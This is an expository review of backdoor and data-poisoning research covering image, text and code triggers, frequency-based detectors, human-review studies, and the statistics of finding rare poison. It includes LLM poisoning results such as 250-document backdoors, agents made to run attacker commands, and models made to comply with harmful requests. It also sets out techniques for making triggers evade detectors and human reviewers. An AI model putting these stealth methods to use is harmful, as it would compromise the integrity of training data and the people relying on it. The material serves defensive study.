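A program that analyses an image's frequencies may easily detect a change that people can't see in the pixels. Frequency analysis describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves account for gradual changes, such as a sky that pales towards the horizon, and high-frequency waves account for sharp edges and fine grain. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so low frequencies dominate, and a wave's strength falls off roughly as 1/f², where f is its frequency.

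Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found that many triggers add high frequencies to an image, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel. A patch adds them through its sharp edges. Blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more than they normally would, and faint noise consists largely of high frequencies. Adding a pattern to an image adds the pattern's frequencies to the image's own. Photographs have little strength at high frequencies, so even a weak trigger can stand out there.

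The researchers trained a detector on the frequencies of clean images and of copies they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. Although its training data included none of the triggers they later tested, it caught an average of 98.5% of triggered images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99.99% of images with one type of faint noise, while a detector that used pixels caught 56%. For a white-square patch, the frequency detector caught 90.5% and the pixel detector caught 1.4%.

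The false-alarm rate depended on the dataset. The published accuracies imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of clean German traffic signs. When the researchers applied the CIFAR-10 detector to the traffic signs without retraining, it flagged about 63% of the clean ones. Retraining it on 100 clean and 100 altered signs reduced this to about 17%, but the detection rate for a blended trigger fell from 96% to 46%.

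Zeng and colleagues then tried to make triggers without the rapid waves. Filtering the waves out of existing patterns weakened the attack. Its success rate averaged 75.5%, and clean accuracy fell to 76.3%, compared with 85.5% for an unpoisoned model. A smooth pattern optimised to influence the network worked much better, with 97.3% attack success and 84.5% clean accuracy. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021), apparently referring to these triggers, describes them as smooth but visible, so removing the frequency trace may have made the triggers easier to see again.

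The detector also improved once its training included the optimised smooth trigger. It then correctly classified 82.5% of images with and without that trigger, and it caught 89.4% of images with filtered triggers it had not seen. When trained on a simple filtered pattern instead, the detector learned to recognise only that pattern and missed other filtered triggers.

Later attackers placed triggers directly in an image's frequencies, but this doesn't automatically hide them. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) warns that carelessly designed frequency triggers leave recognisable artefacts of their own, so its attack limits the change in both pixels and frequencies.

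Yin and colleagues tried to hide a trigger simultaneously in an image's pixels, its frequencies, and the features a network uses to recognise a class. They built the trigger from features that a clean model already used for the target class, spread it over a small part of the frequency range, and capped the change to any one pixel. A frequency detector based on Zeng and colleagues' method flagged every traffic sign with an ordinary patch trigger, but only 1.5% of those with Yin and colleagues' trigger, the same as its false-alarm rate on clean signs.

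The same detector caught 100% of the signs with noise that differed from image to image, because the noise still left a common trace in the frequencies. It caught only 6% of the warped signs, presumably because warping adds no sharp-edged pattern.

Even with the triple disguise, a method that groups samples by the activity they cause inside the network still separated the poisoned ones. The disguises can also interfere with one another. When Yin and colleagues put the trigger into too many frequencies on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded less often. They suspect the cap on pixel changes had erased part of the signal.

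### Triggers in text

Changes are harder to hide in text than in images. A pixel's value can go from 120 to 121 without anyone noticing, but no change from "good" to another word is that small. Text also has fewer places to hide a change. A 224 by 224 colour image contains about 150,000 numbers, while sentences in one standard set of film reviews average 19 words.

Attackers can hide a trigger from human readers by replacing letters with lookalikes. The Latin "e" and the Cyrillic "е" look the same on a screen, but computers store them as different characters. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used such swaps to get toxic comments past a filter. The software that splits text into tokens did not recognise the altered words and marked them as unknown, which gave the model a strong signal. Attack success reached 97.9% with 0.3% of the training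 data poisoned. However, a basic spell-checker can catch the swaps because the altered words are not in its dictionary.

Most other text triggers have to be visible, but some look more ordinary than others. A rare token such as "cf" is easy for a model to learn because it hardly ever appears elsewhere, but it looks out of place. Software can measure this with perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text a low probability for its length. If a text of m words has probability P, its perplexity is P^(−1/m). *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) describes a defence, ONION, that deletes words from a sentence and measures how the perplexity changes. If deleting "cf" greatly lowers the perplexity, "cf" is a likely trigger.

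A trigger can be a whole sentence that is grammatical and on topic, such as "I watched this 3D movie" in a film review, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of reviews repeat it word for word. Li, Liu and colleagues avoided this repetition by having a language model write a different sentence for each poisoned sample, so the classifier had to learn the general style of the machine-written text. With 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time. The generated sentences repeated phrases somewhat more than natural ones did, but not enough for a reader to notice easily.

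An attacker can also change a sentence's grammar while keeping its meaning. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) rewrote sentences to open with a subordinate clause, so that "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and sometimes nearly 100%, but the researchers poisoned 20% to 30% of the training data. A writing style can also serve as the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites text to sound like the Bible or poetry and succeeds more than 90% of the time.

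These subtler triggers tend to be weaker. According to *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), inserting words gives notably higher attack success than paraphrasing. A defender who has found some of the poisoned sentences can also identify a grammatical trigger. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) does this by picking out the sentence structure that occurs most often among them.

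Researchers still test new defences on these familiar types. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) used rare tokens, a fixed phrase and the same subordinate-clause structure as *Hidden Killer* as its triggers. Success against those three is little evidence that a defence would work against a trigger such as the name of a public figure.

A name or topic is the closest thing in text to the sunglasses. Users mention people and companies all the time, so they can activate the backdoor without knowing it exists. But even an ordinary trigger can leave suspicious training data. *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) tested an older method that puts the name into sentences with the wrong sentiment label. With "Albert Einstein" as the trigger, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time without filtering and 8.4% of the time after several filters had removed suspicious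 samples. The paper's own attack leaves the name out of the poisoned samples.

### Why a trigger has to be regular

Poisoned examples must have something in common, whether it is a pattern of pixels, a way of bending the picture, a kind of object or a sentence structure. If every poisoned image carried an unrelated change, the model could memorise the individual images but would have no general rule to learn, so a new image with yet another change would not set off the backdoor. Because the examples share a feature, a defender who looks for the right kind of feature can find it too.

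Qi and colleagues faced this trade-off when they chose their sentence structure. They picked one that was rare in the training data so that the poisoned samples would be clearly separate from the clean ones, which makes the link to the target label easier to learn. But this separation also makes an unexpected cluster of such sentences easier to notice.

Lin and colleagues found that their attack weakened as the trigger became fainter, as happened with Turner and colleagues' clean-label trigger. Faint triggers may also fail outside the computer, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that several invisible triggers were sensitive to visual distortion, whereas Nguyen and Tran's warp still worked nearly 100% of the time when they photographed the images displayed on a screen.

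A faint trigger can still be more effective than a visible one if the attacker designs it around the way networks process images. Lin and colleagues used a publicly available model to find small pixel changes that greatly alter a network's representations. They gave each of 1,000 classes its own trigger and poisoned only two images per class. Their attack succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the older, more visible triggers. With about eight poisoned images per class, the difference almost disappeared (93.8% against 92.9%).

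This strength depends on the victim's network resembling the one the attacker used. With two poisoned images per class, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on a larger network of the same family but only 5% of the time on a vision transformer, which processes images differently. With eight per class, success on the transformer rose to 75%, but there were four times as many poisoned images for someone to find.

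## What people notice when they inspect poisoned data

Researchers who design triggers often call them invisible after calculating a similarity score or looking at a few pictures themselves. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested such claims on other people in *Hide and Seek*. They recreated 20 published attacks on six image datasets and collected 1,526 completed questionnaires containing 30,369 judgements. On average, people noticed the alterations well over half the time, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of trigger and what they could compare the image to.

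Ten of the 20 attacks install backdoors. The other ten are evasion attacks, which alter an image to fool an unpoisoned model. Averages over all 20 therefore describe altered images in general, so the results for particular kinds of trigger are a better guide to backdoors.

### Reviewers with and without something to compare

Liu and colleagues recruited final-year and graduate computer science students at three institutions because they resemble the people who would check a dataset in practice. Each questionnaire had 20 items, and there were three versions:

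- Some people saw pairs of images, an original beside an altered copy, and said whether the two looked identical. In a tenth of the pairs they really were identical. Someone who owns the original dataset could make this comparison.
- Others saw three clean images from a dataset and then marked 20 more images from it as benign or suspicious.
- The rest did the same task without the clean examples, like a user who knows little about the data.

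The table gives the share of images, or of pairs in the side-by-side version, that people flagged.

| What people saw | Beside the original | With three clean examples | With no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All altered images | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Patches | 92.7% | 89.0% | About 90% |
| Changes to the whole image, such as filters and blends | 72.9% | About 50% | 53.7% |
| Warping alone | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
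| Clean images (false alarms) | 5.23% | 12.46% | 23.70% |

People caught patches about nine times in ten, whether or not they had anything to compare them with. They took a median of 91 seconds to check 20 pairs and 66 seconds to check 20 single images with clean examples, or just over three seconds per single image.

The results were very different for an Instagram-style photo filter, which people noticed 98.6% of the time when they could see the original. Without the original, they flagged only 33% to 39% of the filtered images. The filter changes the colours of the whole picture, which is obvious next to the original but otherwise looks like something a photographer might have done on purpose. Reviewers of poisoned data usually don't have the originals, so the lower figures are closer to how often they would notice such a trigger in practice.

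People noticed the faint noise used in backdoors 70% to 80% of the time, compared with roughly 50% to 60% for similar noise in evasion attacks. Liu and colleagues found that teaching a model something new, as a backdoor must, took stronger noise than exploiting a weakness the model already has, as an evasion attack does.

They also report that people easily detected clean-label poison, with or without clean examples. The participants were looking for signs of tampering rather than checking labels. None of the image studies described here mentions showing people the labels, though a wrong label is the easiest clue to a dirty-label attack.

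### Better judgement or more suspicion

Reviewers with no clean examples caught 67.9% of the altered images, compared with 62.2% for reviewers who had them, but they also wrongly flagged nearly twice as many clean images. Detection rates have to be read alongside false-positive rates, because a reviewer who flagged every image would catch all the altered ones without telling them apart from the clean ones.

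Psychologists combine them in a measure called the sensitivity index, or d′. It assumes that every image gives the viewer some feeling of suspicion, which varies from one viewing to the next. For clean images, these feelings form a bell curve. For altered images, they form another bell curve of the same width but with a higher average. The viewer flags any image that feels suspicious enough. A nervous viewer sets this threshold low, which raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate without moving the two curves apart. The index measures the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

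d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of 0, so z(0.5) = 0, and about 84% lies to the left of 1, so z(0.84) is about 1. If people flag altered and clean images equally often, d′ is 0.

For the two versions of the study that used single images:

- With clean examples: d′ = z(0.622) − z(0.1246) = 0.31 − (−1.15) = 1.46
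- Without clean examples: d′ = z(0.679) − z(0.2370) = 0.46 − (−0.72) = 1.18

The reviewers without examples were worse at telling altered images from clean ones. They caught more altered images because they were quicker to flag any image, altered or clean. At the other group's false-alarm rate of 12.46%, their d′ of 1.18 would have given them a detection rate of about 51%.

Liu and colleagues noticed the extra false alarms and described these reviewers as more aggressive. They still concluded that people who don't know the dataset are no more likely to miss altered images. The raw detection rate supports this, but the d′ values suggest that knowing the dataset does help people tell altered images from unaltered ones.

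People detected 17.8% of warped images when they had clean examples and 32.6% when they didn't, but d′ hardly changed, going from 0.23 to 0.27. In both cases, they flagged warped images only slightly more often than clean ones. For patches, by comparison, d′ was about 2.4 when people had clean examples.

These values are approximate because they pool many people, attacks and datasets. The false alarm rate varied by dataset. On MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits on backgrounds cut from photographs, people wrongly flagged 30.3% of clean images when they had examples and 48.8% when they didn't. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the rate stayed below 5.5% in all three versions of the study. The simple formula for d′ doesn't apply to the side-by-side version, because comparing two pictures is a different task from judging one.

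### Tests by the designers of attacks

Some researchers have tested their own triggers on people, usually with fewer participants but more instruction. Nguyen and Tran tested their warping attack on 40 people. They took 25 photographs of traffic signs, made a poisoned copy of each and mixed the 50 images together. The participants first learned how the attack worked and what its effects looked like. They caught 61.4% of the warped signs and wrongly flagged 17.4% of the clean ones, which gives a d′ of 1.23.

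The same people caught between 91% and 99% of the images with four older kinds of trigger, so warping was much harder to spot. But a detection rate of 61.4% is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, which calls the warped images "natural and undetectable by humans". Among the signs that people caught most often, one had a circle that was not quite round and another had a slightly curved right edge.

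Wang and colleagues tested whether people could spot their object triggers. They took ten pictures to which an image generator had added a harness and mixed them with ten ordinary pictures that already contained one. Forty people who had learned how the attack worked tried to pick out the poisoned pictures. They flagged 41.5% of the poisoned pictures and 44.0% of the ordinary ones, so d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was about zero.

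This is good evidence that people could not tell an inserted harness from a real one. It doesn't show that they failed to see the harness, or that a reviewer would not be suspicious of a dataset with unusually many harnesses. Wang and colleagues compared inserted harnesses with real ones because their trigger is meant to be visible. But they tested the rival attacks against clean images, as is usual, so their comparison between attacks partly reflects the difference in testing.

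In their 2026 work on generated training images, Xiang and colleagues showed 20 people groups of four clean images and one poisoned image, and the participants had to pick the poisoned one. The researchers prepared 200 groups from each of three datasets and told the participants about the typical features of backdoor triggers. On average, people chose wrongly in 80.22% of the groups, about the same as the 80% expected from random guessing.

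In a forced choice, everyone has to pick exactly one image from each group, so a suspicious person can't raise their score by flagging more images, as they could if they judged images one at a time. Error rates were also consistent, between 79.45% and 80.78% on the three datasets, which included both tiny and larger images.

### Why the same attack gets different results

Three teams tested the warping attack on people, and their results differ widely:

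| Test of the warping attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, with clean examples | 17.8% | 12.46% | 0.23 |
| Liu and colleagues, without examples | 32.6% | 23.70% | 0.27 |
| Wang and colleagues | 57.7% | 28.5% | 0.76 |
| Nguyen and Tran | 61.4% | 17.4% | 1.23 |

The instructions participants received probably explain much of the gap. Nguyen and Tran's participants knew they were looking for warped signs, and every poisoned image had the same kind of trigger, so they could check whether circles were round and edges straight, and improve with practice. Wang and colleagues also briefed their participants. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants were told only to look for suspicious images, and the altered ones could come from any of 20 attacks. Real reviewers are more like Liu and colleagues' participants, because they don't know which trigger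 an attacker has used.

How easily people notice an alteration also depends on the picture. A small distortion is easier to see in a traffic sign, which has a regular shape, than in a bird, whose exact outline few people know. Liu and colleagues found that warps, blends and small patches were harder to notice in larger images, where a small patch takes up less of the picture. Noise was harder to notice in images full of detail, while nearly every alteration stood out against a plain background. Results for small pictures of digits may therefore be a poor guide to how well people would spot alterations in ordinary photographs, and vice versa.

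Wang and colleagues used only ten poisoned images for each attack, so two or three badly warped ones could have noticeably shifted the detection rate.

Participants in these tests also expect to find altered images. Half of the images were poisoned in Nguyen and Tran's test and in Wang and colleagues' test, as were one in five in Xiang and colleagues' test. In Liu and colleagues' side-by-side version, 90% of the pairs differed. Poisoned images are usually far rarer in a real dataset, so a reviewer has less reason to flag one that looks only slightly odd.

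Warping's designers recorded a higher detection rate for it than either of the other teams did, although researchers might be expected to make their own attacks look good. Bias can also enter less directly, because designers choose the question, the pictures and the strength of the rival triggers. Independent tests are valuable mainly because the people making those choices have nothing to gain from a particular result.

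Detection rates for the most obvious triggers were similar across studies. Nguyen and Tran's participants caught 91.3% of patches, close to Liu and colleagues' figures. For triggers made by blending in another image, Nguyen and Tran found a detection rate of 98.6% and Wang and colleagues found 98.0%. A study's set-up seems to make the most difference when a trigger is near the limit of what people can see.

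### When a result at chance means nobody was looking

Liu and colleagues first planned to use workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave out 200 of the side-by-side questionnaires at $0.50 each, and accepted only workers who had had more than 95% of their past work approved. Each questionnaire included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones. The workers called about half of the pairs of each kind different.

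People with normal eyesight don't confuse two completely different pictures half the time, so the answers were almost certainly random. Liu and colleagues cited other reports of careless workers and automated accounts on the site, and stopped using it. Without the control questions, they might have taken the random answers as evidence that people can't see the triggers.

A study that finds people guessing should also show that they were paying attention. Nguyen and Tran did this by including older triggers that their participants caught nearly every time, as did Wang and colleagues. Xiang and colleagues reported results only for their own attack. Their 20 invited participants were probably more careful than anonymous workers, but a few groups with an obvious trigger would have made the result much more convincing.

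### Similarity scores and human judgement

Studies with people take time, so researchers would like to use a metric instead. Liu and colleagues tested 24 metrics, including PSNR and SSIM. They generated 1,000 altered images for each attack on each dataset and compared the average scores with how often people noticed the alterations.

They did this with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and values near 0 mean little relation. If a similarity score such as PSNR works well, it should have a strong negative correlation with detection, because images closer to the original should be harder to catch.

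The scores worked fairly well when people could see the original. The correlation was −0.82 for PSNR and −0.77 for SSIM, and 11 of the 24 measures had a correlation stronger than 0.7 in either direction. With three clean examples instead of the original, the correlations weakened to −0.59 for PSNR and −0.58 for SSIM. With no examples, they weakened to −0.48 and −0.50. None of the 24 measures correlated strongly in either case.

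This makes sense because the scores measure distance from the original, while people who can't see the original judge only whether the picture looks normal. The photo filter had an average PSNR of 12.6, the worst of any attack in the study, yet most people didn't flag it when they had no original. A black-and-white patch of 4 by 4 pixels had a much better PSNR of 25.2 and an SSIM of 0.95, but patches as a group were the easiest triggers to spot. Someone who chose between the two by PSNR or SSIM would pick the one that people were more likely to notice.

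In *Sneaky Spikes*, Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) found a similar mismatch in recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures. Static and moving square triggers had an SSIM of 98.5%, close to a perfect score, yet the researchers describe similar squares used in earlier work as easily visible to a person.

Scores are more useful for comparing triggers of the same type. Among attacks that add noise to the whole image, the correlation between PSNR and detection was −0.80 with clean examples and −0.75 without. A worse score among these attacks mostly means stronger noise, which is easier to see. The maximum pixel change did not help, with correlations of 0.05 and 0.04, presumably because many of the attacks limited the change to the same 8 levels out of 255. Liu and colleagues concluded that noise of this strength across a whole image is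 too strong to go unnoticed.

### Judging sentences

People can also miss a trigger in text if it fits its surroundings. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in small add-on files that adapt a language model to a particular job. They showed 34 people sets of five texts, each including one with a trigger, and asked which text seemed least natural. Eighteen were graduate students in computer science, and the rest were students in other fields. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, or for about seven people.

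One model was supposed to hide personal details, and its trigger was "SHOW ME ALL OF THE PRIVACY MASK ITEMS". This stood out in the middle of a text about a property dispute, and 33 people (97.1%) picked it out. The researchers then replaced it with "See official website for more details." Only 15 people (44.1%) picked out the new trigger, while the attack success rate fell only slightly, from 82.0% to 79.7%.

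For a model that judges whether a chatbot's answers are safe, the researchers shortened a stiff, formal trigger sentence to "Okay, based on what you asked for". Eight people (23.5%) found the new version, about as many as would by guessing. The attack success rate rose slightly, from 92.6% to 93.9%. In both cases, the trigger became much harder to notice, with little or no loss in attack success.

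People asked to pick the least natural text did worse than chance when the trigger was a topic. One backdoor responded to mentions of Joe Biden and another to mentions of basketball players. Questions about either are natural, so naturalness didn't help people find the trigger. A reviewer of poisoned training data might still be suspicious of the attacker's chosen responses, such as insults about Biden or advice to buy a particular drug.

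The study's percentages suggest that each person answered one question per trigger, so every result depends on a single set of five texts. The sentence about the official website might have been easier or harder to spot among other texts. But the near-perfect result for the trigger in capital letters shows that the participants were trying.

### Judging code

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave reviewers more time and a more realistic proportion of poisoned samples. They asked three software engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience, to search three sets of 375 code samples for poisoned ones. Each set came from training data that was 5% poisoned. The engineers knew what data poisoning was, but not what the triggers looked like.

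In one set, the trigger was always the same piece of dead code, which has no effect on what the program does. All three engineers found every poisoned sample, in 44 minutes on average. In another, the dead code varied from sample to sample, and they found 88.9% in an average of 67 minutes. In the last set, the triggers were renamed variables, with different names in each sample. The engineers spent 126 minutes on it and found 4.45%. Their individual percentages fit a set with 15 poisoned samples, where two engineers found one each and the third found none.

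In the interviews, one engineer said he noticed an exception-handling statement he had already seen, realised that it appeared three times, and searched in his code editor for all the other copies. Searching for an exact match didn't work for the varied dead code, so another engineer had to reread the code. The first engineer found no common pattern in the code with renamed variables and ended up flagging code that looked messy.

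People noticed the fixed trigger more because it was repeated than because any single sample looked odd. The questionnaires about images can hardly capture this clue because they ask people to judge one item at a time. A reviewer who can sort, search and compare a whole dataset may find a repeated trigger that looks harmless in any one sample, but may never see the repetition if given only a few samples.

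Most of the renamed samples that the engineers flagged seem to have been clean. The paper gives a "false positive rate" of 97% for this set, but the numbers make sense only if that means the share of flagged samples that were clean. The formula for d′ uses the usual false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean samples that were flagged, so the 97% can't go into it.

Three people are also too few to support precise conclusions. Yang and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in completion times (p < 0.01), using a test that ranks the times. The exact version of that test can't produce a p-value below 0.05 if it compares three completion times from one condition with three from another. The gap between 100% and 4.45% is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference, but other engineers might have found noticeably more or fewer of the renamed samples.

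### Inspecting a model with a visual tool

People can also look for signs of a backdoor in the trained model if a tool turns its behaviour into pictures. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, built such a tool and tested it on 15 people with computer science backgrounds who knew the basics of machine learning but were unfamiliar with backdoors.

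The tool first makes the classifier less sensitive to tiny changes. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, removes most of the noise, and takes the classifier's most common answer. It then looks for changes to an image that make this steadier classifier misclassify it. If the classifier has a backdoor, the altered images often contain dense patches of colour that resemble the trigger. The user can cut out a patch, or copy its colour, and test whether it works as a trigger on other images.

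The researchers divided the participants into three groups of five and asked them to decide which classifiers were poisoned. The first group used the full tool and was right 89% of the time. The second used a version without the noise step, which made the patterns less distinct, and was right 68% of the time. The third used saliency maps, which are commonly used to highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. This group was right 52% of the time, about what guessing would give if half the classifiers were poisoned.

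The full tool probably helped because its users could test their suspicions. The triggers they cut from the altered images worked on 97% of images when the classifier was poisoned and on 6% when it was clean. Patches cut at random from the same altered images worked 8% of the time on poisoned classifiers, so the users were choosing the right places to cut.

Each group had five people, so one unusually good or bad participant could move its average by several points. The classifiers also came from the simplest round of a public collection, and all the triggers were patches. Sun and colleagues say that their method can't directly handle warps, filters or blends. The tool therefore helps most with patches, which people already catch about nine times in ten when they can see the poisoned images. With the tool, people can catch them using only the model and some test images.

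## Why rare poison escapes review of large datasets

Human review of a large dataset can fail even when every trigger is plainly visible. People who look at an image with a patch trigger notice the patch about nine times in ten, but they may never open a poisoned image, and any they flag may be lost among false alarms.

### How many items a reviewer has to check

Suppose a reviewer checks n items chosen at random from a dataset with poisoning rate r. Each item is clean with probability 1 − r, so all n are clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned item is:

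P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a fraction r of a dataset is poisoned, a reviewer must check ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) randomly chosen items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned item. When r is small, this is close to 3/r. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the reviewer needs to check about 300 items. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, the reviewer needs to check about 1.2 million.

One strange item may look like an accident, but repetition revealed the trigger in Yang and colleagues' study of code. The table therefore also gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least two poisoned items.

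| Poisoning rate | Sample for at least one | Sample for at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |
| 0.00025% (250 in 100 million) | About 1.2 million | About 1.9 million |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned item. Someone who recognises 62% of them needs a sample about 1.6 times as large. Large datasets also take a long time to review. Reviewing 1.2 million images would take 1,100 hours at the pace of Liu and colleagues' participants, and reviewing the same number of documents at one minute each would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

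If a fraction r of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 3/r items contains only three poisoned ones on average, so deleting them leaves nearly all the poison in place. Finding one is useful mainly if it helps reviewers find the rest, as it can when the trigger is a fixed phrase.

### Where the figure of 250 documents comes from

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got more training text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. They also varied the amount of clean text and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

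Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens, to train models to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably worse.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Clean documents presumably do little to weaken the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

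If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the dataset grows, a reviewer needs a larger random sample to have the same chance of finding one. With 250 poisoned documents, the reviewer must read about 1.2% of the dataset for a 95% chance, regardless of the dataset's size.

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues further trained an existing model on poisoned data. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another made a model comply with harmful requests. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

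Souly and colleagues measured how much poison an attack needs and didn't try to hide the poison. Anyone who opened a gibberish document would see that something was wrong. They also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes it as covering simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

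More complex behaviours seem to need more poison. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to make an AI agent misuse its tools. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes triggers that work only when several strings appear together. When the trigger combined ten strings, most attacks fell short of the required accuracy even with 10,000 training examples.

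The poisoned text behind subtler backdoors can still be rare by a reviewer's standards. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command, then gave the model the kind of clean training developers use to build agents. With 0.1% of the original training text poisoned, their largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary-looking trigger and 10.5% of prompts with a rare string as the trigger. The attack still worked occasionally with 0.0005% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

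### When most flags are false alarms

A developer who can afford to check every item still has to decide what to do with the ones that reviewers flag. If D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged items that are poisoned is:

rD / [rD + (1 − r)F]

In Liu and colleagues' study, people who had seen clean examples detected 62.2% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 12.46% of clean ones. At those rates, people reviewing 10,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, would flag about 62 poisoned images and 1,234 clean ones, so only about 5% of the flagged images would be poisoned. These rates come from a laboratory study and may differ in real review.

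More obvious triggers would hardly help. With patches, which the same group caught 89% of the time, about 7% of the flagged images would be poisoned. Even perfect detection would raise that share only to 7.5%, because nearly all the flagged images are clean ones that looked odd. Reducing false alarms would help more. For half the flagged images to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6%.

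Reviewing text may be no easier. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a study of fraudulent email, people discarded 66% of the phishing messages and 22% of the genuine ones. If reviewers flagged poisoned and clean items at those rates in a dataset with 1% poison, about 3% of the flagged items would be poisoned.

A second reviewer could check every image the first one flagged. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag 39 poisoned images and 154 clean ones, so 20% of the images flagged by both would be poisoned. But they would now miss 61 of the 100 poisoned images. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent either, since a blurry picture can look suspicious to both.

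If 250 of 100 million documents were poisoned, the same rates would produce about 156 correct flags and 12.5 million false ones, or one correct flag in 80,000. A language model could read that much text, but if it caught the same share of poisoned documents, it could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 640,000 for half its flags to be correct.

A developer could delete every flagged document without checking it. That would leave about 95 of the 250 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But it would also discard an eighth of the clean data, and an attacker who had started with 700 poisoned documents would still have about 265 in the dataset.

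### People miss rare targets more often

The calculations above assume that reviewers spot poison as reliably when it is rare as when it is common. Research on visual search suggests they may not. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

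*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested for the effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, where about 1% of the scans then showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The two settings also differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful during normal screening, when they thought the patients were real.

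Rarer targets may be even harder to find. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection fell steeply as targets became less frequent. Players in that study spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science.

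*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted stronger evidence before they reported one. Their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average effect.

A shift of this kind would reduce false alarms as well as detection. Liu and colleagues' participants with clean examples had a d′ of about 1.46. If they became cautious enough to flag only 1% of clean images, they would detect about 19% of poisoned images at the same d′. In the set of 10,000 images, they would flag 19 poisoned images and 99 clean ones. About one flag in six would be correct, but they would miss about four-fifths of the poisoned images.

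Applying this research to data review is an inference, since the experiments used luggage, medical scans and simple shapes. The low-prevalence effect may also be weaker for people who review training data, because they seldom learn whether a flag was correct. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed judgements from hundreds of people who labelled pictures of skin lesions in an app. When the app told them after each picture whether they were right, they became more reluctant to report cancer if it was rare. Without that feedback, rarity had no significant effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* also found no low-prevalence effect, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

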